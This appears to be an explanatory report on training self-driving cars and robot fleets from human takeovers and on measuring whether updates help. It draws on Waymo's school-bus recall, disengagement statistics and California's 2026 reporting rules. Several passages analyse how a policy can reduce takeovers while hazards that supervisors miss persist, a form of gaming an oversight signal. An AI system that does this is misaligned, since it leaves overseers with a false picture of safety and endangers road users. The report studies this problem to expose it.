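The obvious place to look is drives without a takeover. B has 992 such turns, and six of them contain a hazard. A reviewer who watched 100 at random would have only about a 47% chance of finding even one. Companies therefore need automatic searches for short times to collision, hard braking by other road users or traffic violations, with people checking the results. They can also test each new version in the same difficult simulated scenes, where a program can record every near miss. These tools can also miss hazards, but not because of boredom, as a human reviewer might.

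Crash reports are another independent measure, and they prompted the Avride investigation. But they are a poor guide for training because serious crashes are rare and the measure changes only after someone has been hit.

Staying near an earlier policy helps avoid C. If A is already on the road, RIFT would heavily penalize a change to C, because a policy that never turns left is very different from A. B is much closer to A. RIFT's main guarantee is that the new policy won't trigger more interventions than the earlier one, and a change from A to B easily meets it. This method preserves whatever the earlier policy did well, but it can't detect a new hazard that drivers overlook.

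A separate evaluator can help if it learns from something other than takeovers. Q-OIL trains a robot with two evaluators, called critics. One adds a bonus for the actions people take when they intervene, to encourage the robot to try them. The other learns only from whether the robot completes the task.

Both critics take their estimate of what will happen after each action from the task-only critic. Otherwise the bonus would spread to the steps before the intervention, and the robot would learn to repeat the mistakes that made people step in. The researchers report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods.

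It is easy to check whether a robot has picked up a cube or a car has reached its destination, but the car may have cut off cyclists on the way. An evaluator for driving therefore needs separate evidence about danger. Waymo's Critic searches driving logs without waiting for a takeover, so it has the right kind of independence from takeovers, but it shares a foundation model with the policy it evaluates.

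Even without changing the training, researchers can report takeovers alongside a result that doesn't depend on them. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) does this for WHIRL, a method for robot hands. On five real tasks, people intervened less often with WHIRL than with a comparable method, and the robot's success rate was 15 to 30 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative. In one cube task, it succeeded in all 30 attempts, compared with 25 for an alternative method. The higher success rate meant the researchers could rule out that interventions had fallen because the robot was giving up.

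To show whether fewer takeovers mean safer driving, a car company would need to publish at least the number of takeovers, completed trips and independently found hazards for each version, all from the same roads. Takeovers are the easiest of these to count, and public pressure to report few disengagements gives companies another reason to focus on them.

### No public case from a road fleet

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that training on takeovers has made a road fleet more dangerous while reducing its takeovers. The clear examples come from simulations. Several road cases look similar, but each lacks evidence needed to confirm it.

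NHTSA said Avride's crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The cars might have become too assertive by learning from impatient supervisors, but they might equally have learned this from human driving, or engineers might have set the safety margins too small. The document opening NHTSA's investigation doesn't describe how Avride trained its software, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

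In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. The company planned to update all of them by the end of the month, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen steadily. Without takeover rates for the same period, outsiders can't tell whether operators were taking over less often while the dangerous lane changes continued.

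The evidence about Tesla has a similar gap. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. Condon reports that the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. The software required drivers to watch the road and be ready to take over, so supervision evidently didn't prevent all of the harm. But without a mileage figure, the incident count doesn't show whether the software was getting safer or more dangerous. Tesla also hasn't disclosed whether takeovers count against its driving policy in training.

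The lack of a public case is therefore only weak evidence that the problem doesn't occur. Finding one would require comparing two releases on similar roads and showing that takeovers fell while independently measured hazards rose. Companies have the recordings to do this, but outsiders mostly see crashes, and a policy like B could complete thousands of left turns before one of its unnoticed hazards caused a crash.

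## Combining many vehicles' takeovers and releasing one update

If a car makes a particular dangerous mistake once every million miles, an owner who drives 12,000 miles a year would expect to encounter it once in 83 years. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, so its engineers could expect to record it about twice a week. When NHTSA opened an investigation that month into a Waymo car that had driven past a stopped school bus in Georgia, it likewise judged from the mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

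A large fleet therefore collects enough examples of rare faults to learn from them, but the examples come from different conditions. Right turns on red are legal at most junctions in Los Angeles and illegal at most in New York City, so the same correction can be correct in one city and wrong in the other. A nervous owner and a patient one may respond differently to the same driving. Some cars have more sensors than others. A takeover may also involve a fault that no longer occurs in the current software, which engineers can check by replaying the scene with it.

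### Outvoting a dangerous fault

Even after engineers remove uninformative takeovers, those made for harmless reasons can far outnumber those prompted by dangerous faults. Suppose a fleet sends back 1,000 takeovers from streets where someone was standing at the kerb. In 990 of them, the car slowed for a person waiting for a bus, and the driver overrode it to continue at 30 mph. In the other ten, the person was about to step into the road, and the driver slowed to 10 mph.

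Suppose also that the model can't yet tell these scenes apart, so it has to use one speed, v, for all of them. If it learns by imitation and the loss is the squared error, training looks for the v that minimises

990 · (v − 30)² + 10 · w · (v − 10)²

where w is the weight on each dangerous case. The answer is a weighted average:

v = (990 · 30 + 10 · w · 10) / (990 + 10 · w)

If every takeover counts equally (w = 1), the car passes at 29.8 mph, so the ten dangerous cases have barely changed its speed. With a weight of 100, it passes at about 20 mph.

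That is safer, but it annoys the drivers behind at every bus stop. The car needs to distinguish someone who is waiting from someone who is about to step out. Weighting helps with this too, because the training loss is now much higher when the model treats the two alike.

If engineers mistake one harmless takeover for a dangerous one, a weight of 100 makes that error count 100 times. If all ten dangerous recordings were made at dusk, the large weights may teach the model to slow down at dusk. Engineers can also limit how much any one driver contributes, since an owner who takes over at the same speed bump every working day supplies about 250 recordings a year.

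### Sharing a few people among many robots

In a driverless fleet, which vehicles get human help also determines which corrections the company can train on. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this problem. N robots run one shared policy, and a much smaller number of people, M, supervise them remotely. Each person can help one robot at a time, either by controlling it or by resetting it after a failure it can't recover from.

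At every step, a priority function gives each robot a score. Each free human operator goes to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if an operator is available. Operators stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. The program adds the operators' actions to the training data, and the whole fleet then gets the retrained policy.

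Hoque and colleagues judge a priority function by its return on human effort:

return = (M / N) · total reward / (1 + total human time)

In the experiments, each completed task earned one point, and human time was measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose ten people supervise 100 robots. Under one rule, the fleet completes 600 tasks with 99 units of human time, which gives a return of 0.6. Under another, it completes only 500 tasks but uses 49 units, which gives a higher return of 1.0.

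The researchers' own priority function gives top priority to robots that need a reset, then to robots whose policy is uncertain, then to robots at risk of failing. At the start of training, though, it leaves failed robots idle so that people can spend their time demonstrating the task. In simulations with 100 robots and ten programs acting as supervisors, it achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. When two people supervised four real robot arms that pushed blocks, the advantage was small. The researchers suggest that uncertainty is a less reliable sign that a robot needs help when the supervisors are real people, who may choose any of several equally good pushes, because a policy that has learned from them can be uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

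A robotaxi company couldn't leave stuck cars in junctions while its staff collected better training examples. The formula also treats a failure mainly as lost work and reset time, which was five steps in the simulations. No number of completed trips should compensate for hitting a pedestrian, so a road fleet would need a separate limit on the risk of harm. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising failures as a possible objective for safety-critical work.

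They also assume that all supervisors are equally good, understand each situation perfectly and can switch between robots without delay, and that the robots don't affect each other. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars got in each other's way and sent requests for help at the same time, which is when a company most needs a good rule for allocating help.

### Ninety-six robots without expert corrections

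*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an attempt to remove most of the need for expert help. Fleets of up to 96 two-armed robots trained on tabletop tasks such as folding a T-shirt, screwing a stool together and packing a phone and its accessories into a box.

Human experts supplied the starting policies. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3% across five tasks, and corrections collected with HG-DAgger raised it to 81.0%. The experts then stopped correcting the robots. Operators only marked each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the table and watched for safety problems. Training continued like this:

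1. The robots attempt the task, and the program puts successful attempts into a shared store.
2. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of it from just before the end.
3. It searches the store for successful stretches with similar camera images and joint positions, usually keeps the best ten, and adds a second of movement on either side.
4. It makes training more likely to use the actions in those stretches.

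The failures show where the policy needs practice, and the successes provide actions to copy. After each search, the program updates the weight of every recorded action sequence:

new weight = 0.88 · old weight + overlap with the retrieved stretches

An action sequence that keeps matching new failures gains weight. Otherwise its weight fades.

The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts on two robots that hadn't supplied any training data. With the largest fleet used for each task, the average success rate reached 97.3%. Packing the phone shows how much the weighting mattered:

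| Policy | Success at packing the phone |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| 16 robots, all successful attempts weighted equally | 64.2% |
| 16 robots, weights guided by failures | 86.7% |
| 96 robots, weights guided by failures | 98.3% |

Copying every success equally made the robots perform worse than when they started. Weighting didn't always prevent this in a small fleet. With eight robots, the full method did worse than the starting policy on both the phone and the stool, perhaps because there were too few successes to match the variety of failures.

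Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied roughly six times as much experience as 16. The comparison can't show whether 16 robots working six times as long would have done just as well.

The earlier stage, which used human corrections, gives some evidence for pooling corrections from different supervisors. On the three harder tasks, corrections from a single robot could make the policy worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. The researchers think the policy may have adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Adding robots helped at first, but the gains levelled off on two of those tasks and partly reversed on the stool task. The researchers suggest that people may not have been able to monitor the larger fleets closely enough.

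### Why roads are harder than tables

The robots could fail often enough to learn from their failures because somebody could reset the table after a robot dropped a phone. A fleet on public roads can't fail that often, so a car company would have to collect most of its failures in simulation or rely on safety drivers to interrupt them.

Success is also harder to label on the road. If an operator marked a completed trip as a success even though the car had passed a cyclist too closely, the close pass would be stored as an example to copy.

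The weighting rule would also need to change, because it depends on how often a failure recurs, regardless of how serious it is. If the company marked every takeover at the kerb as a failure, the harmless complaint would trigger 99 times as many searches as the dangerous fault.

The robots also received new policies while still collecting data. Updating every 500 training steps worked better than every 100 or 1,500. A car company can't update that freely, because each new version may have lost an ability the old one had.

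### When one fix damages another

Suppose engineers train the model further on only the ten recordings of dangerous cases at the kerb. The speed with the smallest error is now 10 mph, so the car slows to that speed at every bus stop, including those it used to pass normally. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The new examples change parameters that older abilities also depend on, and the new training data contains no examples that would preserve those abilities.

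In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger in driving models built from vision-language models, which have already learned from images and text. Developers use these models because their general knowledge might help in unusual situations, but training them on driving data can erode that knowledge.

One remedy for forgetting is to mix old recordings into each round of training, and another is to keep the new model close to the old one, much as RIFT does. Neither guarantees that the model retains everything it learned before. *H2C* (2026) reports a method that reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average. The method in *Complementary Learning System Empowers Online Continual Learning of Vehicle Motion Forecasting* (2025) reduced it by 74.31% in the best case, using traffic data from three countries. Both results are for models that predict other vehicles'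 paths rather than drive a car.

### Learning from disengagements on bus routes

An autonomous bus takes the same difficult turn many times a day, so its disengagements tend to cluster in a few places. *DTCCL* (disengagement-triggered contrastive continual learning) uses these events to retrain a bus's planner, the software that chooses its path (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

The bus records a disengagement when 20 frames of manual driving follow 30 frames of automated driving. The researchers filtered out many needless takeovers by replaying the recorded events in simulation and keeping 756 in which the planner consistently failed.

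For each case, the program creates safe and unsafe variants. A safe variant might move the bus slightly or remove a car that doesn't affect it. An unsafe one might put a braking vehicle in its path or push the bus towards a collision. The network represents each scene as a list of numbers, and training makes the original's list more similar to the safe variant's than to the unsafe variant's. The contrastive loss for this is

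loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ is the original's similarity to the safe variant, s₋ is its similarity to the unsafe one, and τ controls how strongly differences count. If the two similarities are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls towards zero as the safe variant becomes the closer match.

The complete training objective adds two other terms:

total = w₁ · imitation loss + w₂ · contrastive loss + w₃ · stability loss

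The imitation loss compares the planner's output with the human's correction, and the stability loss penalises changes from the current policy. After training, the new policy must pass tests on both ordinary driving and disengagements. If it fails, the buses keep the old one.

Yang and colleagues compared four policies on more than 2,500 simulated scenes from past disengagements. Higher scores are better in every column:

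| Policy | Overall | Time to collision | Staying on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.56 | 42.87 | 98.64 | 41.08 |
| Imitation of the corrections | 51.53 | 60.04 | 99.16 | 44.50 |
| Imitation with safe variants added | 51.23 | 60.72 | 92.22 | 37.74 |
| DTCCL | 69.66 | 85.67 | 99.02 | 75.42 |

The third policy had a better time to collision than the original planner, but it left the drivable area in nearly 8% of tests, up from about 1%, and made less progress. DTCCL avoided both problems. Its comfort score fell slightly, from 61.28 to 58.70, which the researchers attribute to more cautious driving.

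The size of the gain is unclear. Yang and colleagues report 48.6%, but the gain calculated from the scores is 56% over the original planner and 35% over direct imitation. They also don't say whether the test scenes include the 756 training cases.

It is also unclear how well DTCCL prevents forgetting. The researchers didn't test a version without the stability loss, so the improvement could come entirely from the contrastive training. Although their procedure includes a check on ordinary driving, all the published scores come from disengagement scenes, so they wouldn't show whether a bus had become worse at pulling away from an ordinary stop.

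### Testing and releasing a new version

A company can check whether an update has lost abilities by running regression tests, which repeat situations that earlier versions handled correctly. Waymo's library of replayed disengagements can serve this purpose. These tests catch only the failures that their pass criteria cover. For example, a school bus test that ends as soon as the car has stopped will miss a car that stops and then drives on.

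Closed-loop tests can reveal that kind of delayed mistake. Shadow mode adds scenes that nobody thought to simulate. While the released version keeps a car waiting behind a bus, engineers can see whether the new version would have driven off. They can't see what would have happened next, because the real car stayed where it was.

In a staged rollout, the company first sends the update to a small part of the fleet. This limits the harm from a serious fault but may not reveal a rare one. If 5% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week runs the new version for a week, those cars cover 100,000 miles. A fault that occurs once every million miles has about a one in ten chance of appearing.

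If a fault appears, the company can roll back the update by reinstalling the previous version. This works well when the old version was safer, but it also brings back any problems the update had fixed.

Sometimes no available version is safe enough, and the company has to restrict where its cars drive. Waymo did this in spring 2026 because its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA also reported that, in another recall that year, Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones.

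The freeway problem came back, with eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a fix.

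### The school-bus recall

Waymo's recall over stopped school buses began with a software update that made the cars' behavior worse, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The update, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software could then classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on while children might still be crossing.

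The danger came from combining better prediction, which sounds like an improvement, with a rule about priority vehicles that predated the fault. The filing doesn't mention takeovers or state whether the change involved retraining a model, so the case is evidence about releasing updates rather than about learning from human corrections.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected an event that the company later identified as the first known case. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 November to 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

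After the fix, the cars no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The fix also improved their behavior around school buses in other ways. All 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software when Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles. The true fault rate was higher, since the first known case didn't lead to a citation, but a small trial could easily have missed the fault.

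The Austin school district soon disputed that Waymo had solved the problem. It said five violations had occurred after Waymo told it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Some of those cars may not yet have received the fix, because the rollout had only started that day. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Axios reported that Waymo, when it announced the recall, said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

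The rollout can't explain the January violations. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, including one on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In that case, a remote agent wrongly told the car that the bus's signals weren't active. The NTSB lists another violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

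On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had worked. The agency said most of the violations it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. It will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

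Violations continued after the fix, but this doesn't establish that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards could be much longer, so even a much lower rate could produce more violations in total. NHTSA has kept the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, so outsiders can't calculate the rates before and after the fix.

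Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. As of early December 2026, NHTSA hasn't announced a finding. To judge the fix, it would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered under each software version and how many they passed, and it would need to count the remote agents' mistakes separately.

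## What public disengagement reports can and cannot show

To judge whether a fleet has learned from a mistake, outsiders need to know how often the mistake happened before and after an update, and over how many similar miles. Until 2026, the nearest public substitute was the yearly disengagement reports, in which companies told California how often their test cars had stopped driving themselves. These reports are weak evidence of learning because their totals mix easy roads with hard ones and their entries rarely identify a fault. California replaced them in April 2026, and some of the new reports could show a fault coming back.

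### What counted as a disengagement

California's legal definition of a disengagement was narrower than the everyday meaning. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a company had to report a test car leaving autonomous mode if a failure of the technology was detected, or if safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, the company had to report when safety required someone to deactivate the technology. It could leave out a test driver taking over to stop for lunch.

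Every company with a testing permit filed an annual report covering the 12 months to 30 November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, whether the car had a driver, who or what ended the automated driving, and a plain-language account of the circumstances. It also listed the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The rule didn't require companies to report which software version the car was running or what they had done about the fault.

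Companies didn't have to report simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, or driving with systems below Level 3, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The Level 3 threshold excluded takeovers by Tesla's customers. Tesla told the state that it hadn't tested any vehicles in autonomous mode on California's public roads in 2018, The Robot Report noted.

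Driverless service under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers, was exempt too. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles over roughly the same three years, so most of Waymo's driving never appeared in the disengagement reports.

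### What the entries say

Companies often described the cause in two or three words. The Robot Report sorted the 63 disengagements in one early Waymo filing:

| Waymo's description | Number |
|---|---|
| "unwanted maneuver" | 19 |
| "perception discrepancy" | 16 |
| "hardware discrepancy" | 13 |
| "software discrepancy" | 9 |
| "incorrect behavior prediction of other traffic participants" | 5 |
| "a recklessly behaving road user" | 1 |

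A "perception discrepancy" could mean that the car failed to see a pedestrian, or that it mistook a shadow for one. Engineers would need different training data for each. A reader of next year's filing couldn't tell whether the same fault had returned, because another 16 perception discrepancies might have entirely different causes from these.

In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a self-driving company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. According to the California State Assembly briefing, NHTSA found that a diagnostic check could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. Pony.ai corrected the code, and the recall covered three vehicles. An engineer could test that repair by feeding the same rounding difference to the new version. A record that said only "software discrepancy" would have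 been accurate, but it would have left out the detail needed for that test.

### The last full year of reports

Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025, about 4.2 million of them with no driver. A year earlier the total was 4.5 million miles, about 550,000 of them driverless, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

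The campaign group Consumer Watchdog tallied the state's data for three companies in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These miles add up to about 4.7 million, so they probably cover only cars with a safety driver.

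The DMV says the reports aren't designed for comparing companies, so they don't establish that Zoox's software is three times as good as Waymo's. Zoox's figure also rests on just 20 events. Because of chance, that count is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 40,000 to 100,000 miles per disengagement, even if Zoox's cars and roads stayed the same.

Comparing a company with its own past is safer, but still misleading. Waymo's average miles per disengagement rose from 5,596 in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018 and 29,945 in 2020 (Crowe, 2021, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*). By 2025 the average was 36% lower than in 2020, even though Waymo was by then carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California.

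Waymo's success may have lowered the average. When its software can handle a district without a safety driver, Waymo can move those miles to driverless service, where it doesn't have to report disengagements. The safety drivers can then go to places the cars handle less well, so the miles left in the report get harder even as the fleet improves.

Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. These averages can't show whether the software got worse or the company started testing it in more demanding conditions.

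### A better average from the same car

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice of roads matters. Suppose a company's cars have one disengagement per 50,000 miles on highways and one per 5,000 miles in cities. In the first year they drive 100,000 miles on each. In the second year, the company shifts most of the driving to highways:

| | Highway miles | City miles | Expected disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
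|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 + 20 = 22 | About 9,100 |
| Year 2 | 180,000 | 20,000 | 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 | About 26,300 |

The average nearly triples, although the cars drive exactly as well as before on both kinds of road.

Real progress can also look like failure. Suppose that in the third year the company trains its model on city takeovers and halves the city disengagement rate, to one per 10,000 miles. It also goes back to driving 100,000 miles on each kind of road. It should expect 12 disengagements, or one per 16,700 miles, so its published average of miles per disengagement falls by more than a third even though the software improved.

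Separate rates for highways and cities would help, but they can't be calculated from the data California's old rule required. Companies had to report the type of road for each disengagement, but not for the miles they drove. Even separate rates wouldn't account for differences in weather, traffic and time of day. City-centre streets, for example, are much easier to drive at 3 a.m. than at 5 p.m.

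### When nothing happens

A company with no disengagements at all hasn't shown that its rate is zero. If events happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−rn)

If events occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after n miles without an event, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A company that drives 30,000 miles without a disengagement can rule out a rate above one per 10,000 miles, but not a lower one.

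The rule also shows how many miles it takes to check a repair. If a fault makes test drivers take over once every 50,000 miles, engineers who retrain the model need about 150,000 miles without a recurrence to show that the rate has fallen. That is nearly all the test driving Nuro reported for 2025.

Measuring safety takes far more miles when the events are rare and serious. The United States has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than average. The RAND Corporation, a research institute quoted by Consumer Watchdog, similarly concluded that hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, would be needed.

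Both uses of the rule assume that the company records every event and that the roads don't change. If safety drivers overlook a hazard, the company counts those miles as event-free.

### Reasons to report less

Each company decided for itself which events met the definition of a disengagement, as The Robot Report pointed out. If a test driver braked because a cyclist looked unsteady, one company might decide that safety required it and report a disengagement, while another might decide that the car would have coped and not report it. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

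Companies also had good reason to prefer the lower disengagement count. Consumer Watchdog used Nuro's figures to argue that Uber shouldn't put robotaxis with Nuro's technology on the road. A company that told its drivers to take over whenever they felt unsure would look worse by this measure than one that told them to wait, even though taking over early is safer.

The simplest way for a company to improve its average without misreporting anything was to choose easier roads. It could drive simple miles in California and do its difficult testing elsewhere, Sherwood News noted. The state could suspend the permit of a company that failed to file, as it did with Pegasus Technology Holdings after the 2023 reports, but it couldn't easily tell whether a company's judgement about safety was careful or just convenient.

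These incentives don't prove that any company hid disengagements. Self-driving companies questioned the value of the data, and Waymo said early on that the reports didn't reflect its overall testing.

There was still a reasonable case for keeping the reports. They were the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States, according to Claims Journal (2020). A thirtyfold gap like the one between Waymo and Nuro gives regulators a reason to ask questions, even if it may not measure skill. The reports also covered cases where a car drove badly while all its equipment worked, which is probably what "unwanted maneuver" means.

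An early version of a 2024 California bill would have extended disengagement reports to deployed vehicles and called for the exact coordinates of each event, according to LegiScan's *CA AB3061*. The bill didn't become law.

### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV says the old rule made companies report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. The definition of a disengagement didn't require that, which suggests people had come to read it loosely.

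The state adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. The duties began in stages, under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026):

| Report | Vehicles covered | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | All test and deployed vehicles | 28 April 2026 |
| Police notices of traffic violations | All test and deployed vehicles | 1 July 2026 |
| System failures in which a person took over | Test cars with a driver; deployed Level 3 cars | Monthly from 26 August for tests; quarterly, first due by 30 September, for deployment |
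| Immobilisations | Driverless test cars; deployed driverless cars | Same dates |
| Miles driven | All test and deployed vehicles | Same dates |
| Hard braking | Test cars, with or without a driver | Monthly from 26 August |

The closest replacement for a disengagement is the system failure, which the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving "on a sustained basis". Companies must report every case in which a test driver took over in response to a system failure, even if a simulated replay, like those Waymo ran on its Arizona disengagements, ends without a collision.

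But the new definition may leave out the takeovers that matter most for training a driving policy. A test car might start to move on a green arrow meant for another lane, as Musk's Tesla did in Palo Alto, because the policy made a bad choice while the cameras and computer worked perfectly. A company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The definition also covers degraded performance, so the DMV could insist on a broader reading. Until it does, reported failures could fall only because the hardware has become more reliable.

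The Assembly's briefing defines an immobilisation as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, on the spot or remotely. It gives the San Francisco power cut as an example, but nearly all the cars that stopped that day later drove on by themselves, so at most about 60 of the long stops would meet the definition.

The braking rule is more precise. A company must report whenever the automated system brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more, which excludes many residential streets. Each entry includes the kind of object that triggered the braking, so readers can tell whether the car braked for a pedestrian or when nothing was there.

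By early December 2026, the first monthly and quarterly reports were overdue or in the DMV's hands, but none seems to be public.

### New duties for remote staff

California also regulates the people who answer cars' requests for help. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, plus training and certification for each type of request. The company must tell the DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants it needs, which became an urgent question with the power cut. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial fleets.

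The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so companies can keep using staff abroad, as Waymo does in the Philippines. Remote drivers face stricter rules, including three years with a licence and limits on past violations.

Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to provide an emergency line that trained staff answer within 30 seconds, far faster than Waymo did during the power cut.

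None of the regular reports includes the number of requests for help or the share that assistants answered wrongly. An error like the one in Austin, where an assistant told a car that a school bus's signals weren't active, would reach the DMV only through a crash, a police notice or a specific inquiry.

### What crash reports add

Federal crash reporting avoids some of these problems, because a crash doesn't depend on how nervous the driver is. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. California now requires the same reports for vehicles in the state, and will keep requiring them if the federal government withdraws the order.

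According to the Assembly's briefing, companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026. Since 2021 they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 were minor and seven serious. Because these are counts rather than rates, they will tend to rise as fleets grow.

A crash report also doesn't show whose driving needs to change. The briefing cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The human driver behind may have been inattentive in some of these crashes, and the automated car may have braked for no good reason in others. NHTSA investigated Cruise over that kind of braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. The new braking reports could reveal such a fault before it causes a crash.

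Crash rates are better than disengagement reports for judging a whole fleet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, according to Walford (2026), in *Waymo's Driverless Cars Crash Less than Humans*. The institute also said that the federal monitoring system needs improvement. The crash figure is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, but it can't show whether a particular update worked, because a fleet that rarely crashes can still repeat a specific error, such as driving past stopped school buses.

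### Could the new reports show a fault coming back?

Braking reports look the most promising for test cars. Suppose a company reports 40 hard stops with no recognised object in 400,000 miles in September, releases an update, and then reports 10 over the same distance in October. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The entries include coordinates and vehicle identification numbers, so an analyst could also check whether the remaining stops cluster on one road or in a few cars.

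Companies still don't have to divide their miles by type of road, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the cars had moved to quieter streets in October. The required entries for braking, immobilisations and system failures also don't include the software version, so an outsider wouldn't know when the update arrived or which cars had it unless the company announced this.

After an incident, the DMV can ask a company for the software version, a list of all similar incidents and the steps taken to prevent another. This is almost exactly what is needed to judge a repair, but companies can ask to keep business secrets out of the public copy. Companies also don't have to modify their driverless testing permits when they introduce new software, although they do when they change their operating hours.

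Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data, including the software version, whenever a remote supervisor intervenes, the vehicle has a crash or near miss, or it swerves unexpectedly. The keeper must give these data to the federal motor authority on request. German regulators can therefore compare versions, but the public doesn't automatically see the results.

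Reports on robotaxis deployed in California contain less information. They don't include hard braking, and they can't record a driver taking over after a system failure because no driver is aboard. Police notices may be the best way to spot a repeated mistake, because each one identifies the law the car allegedly broke, but an officer has to see the violation. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car and the company has to pass it on. According to the Assembly's briefing, the rules set no specific penalty.

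The DMV banned Waymo from freeways on 11 November 2026 because its cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones. The department called the driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Under the old rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now restrict where a fleet drives, and a company that wants the restriction lifted can submit data on how it has dealt with the problem.

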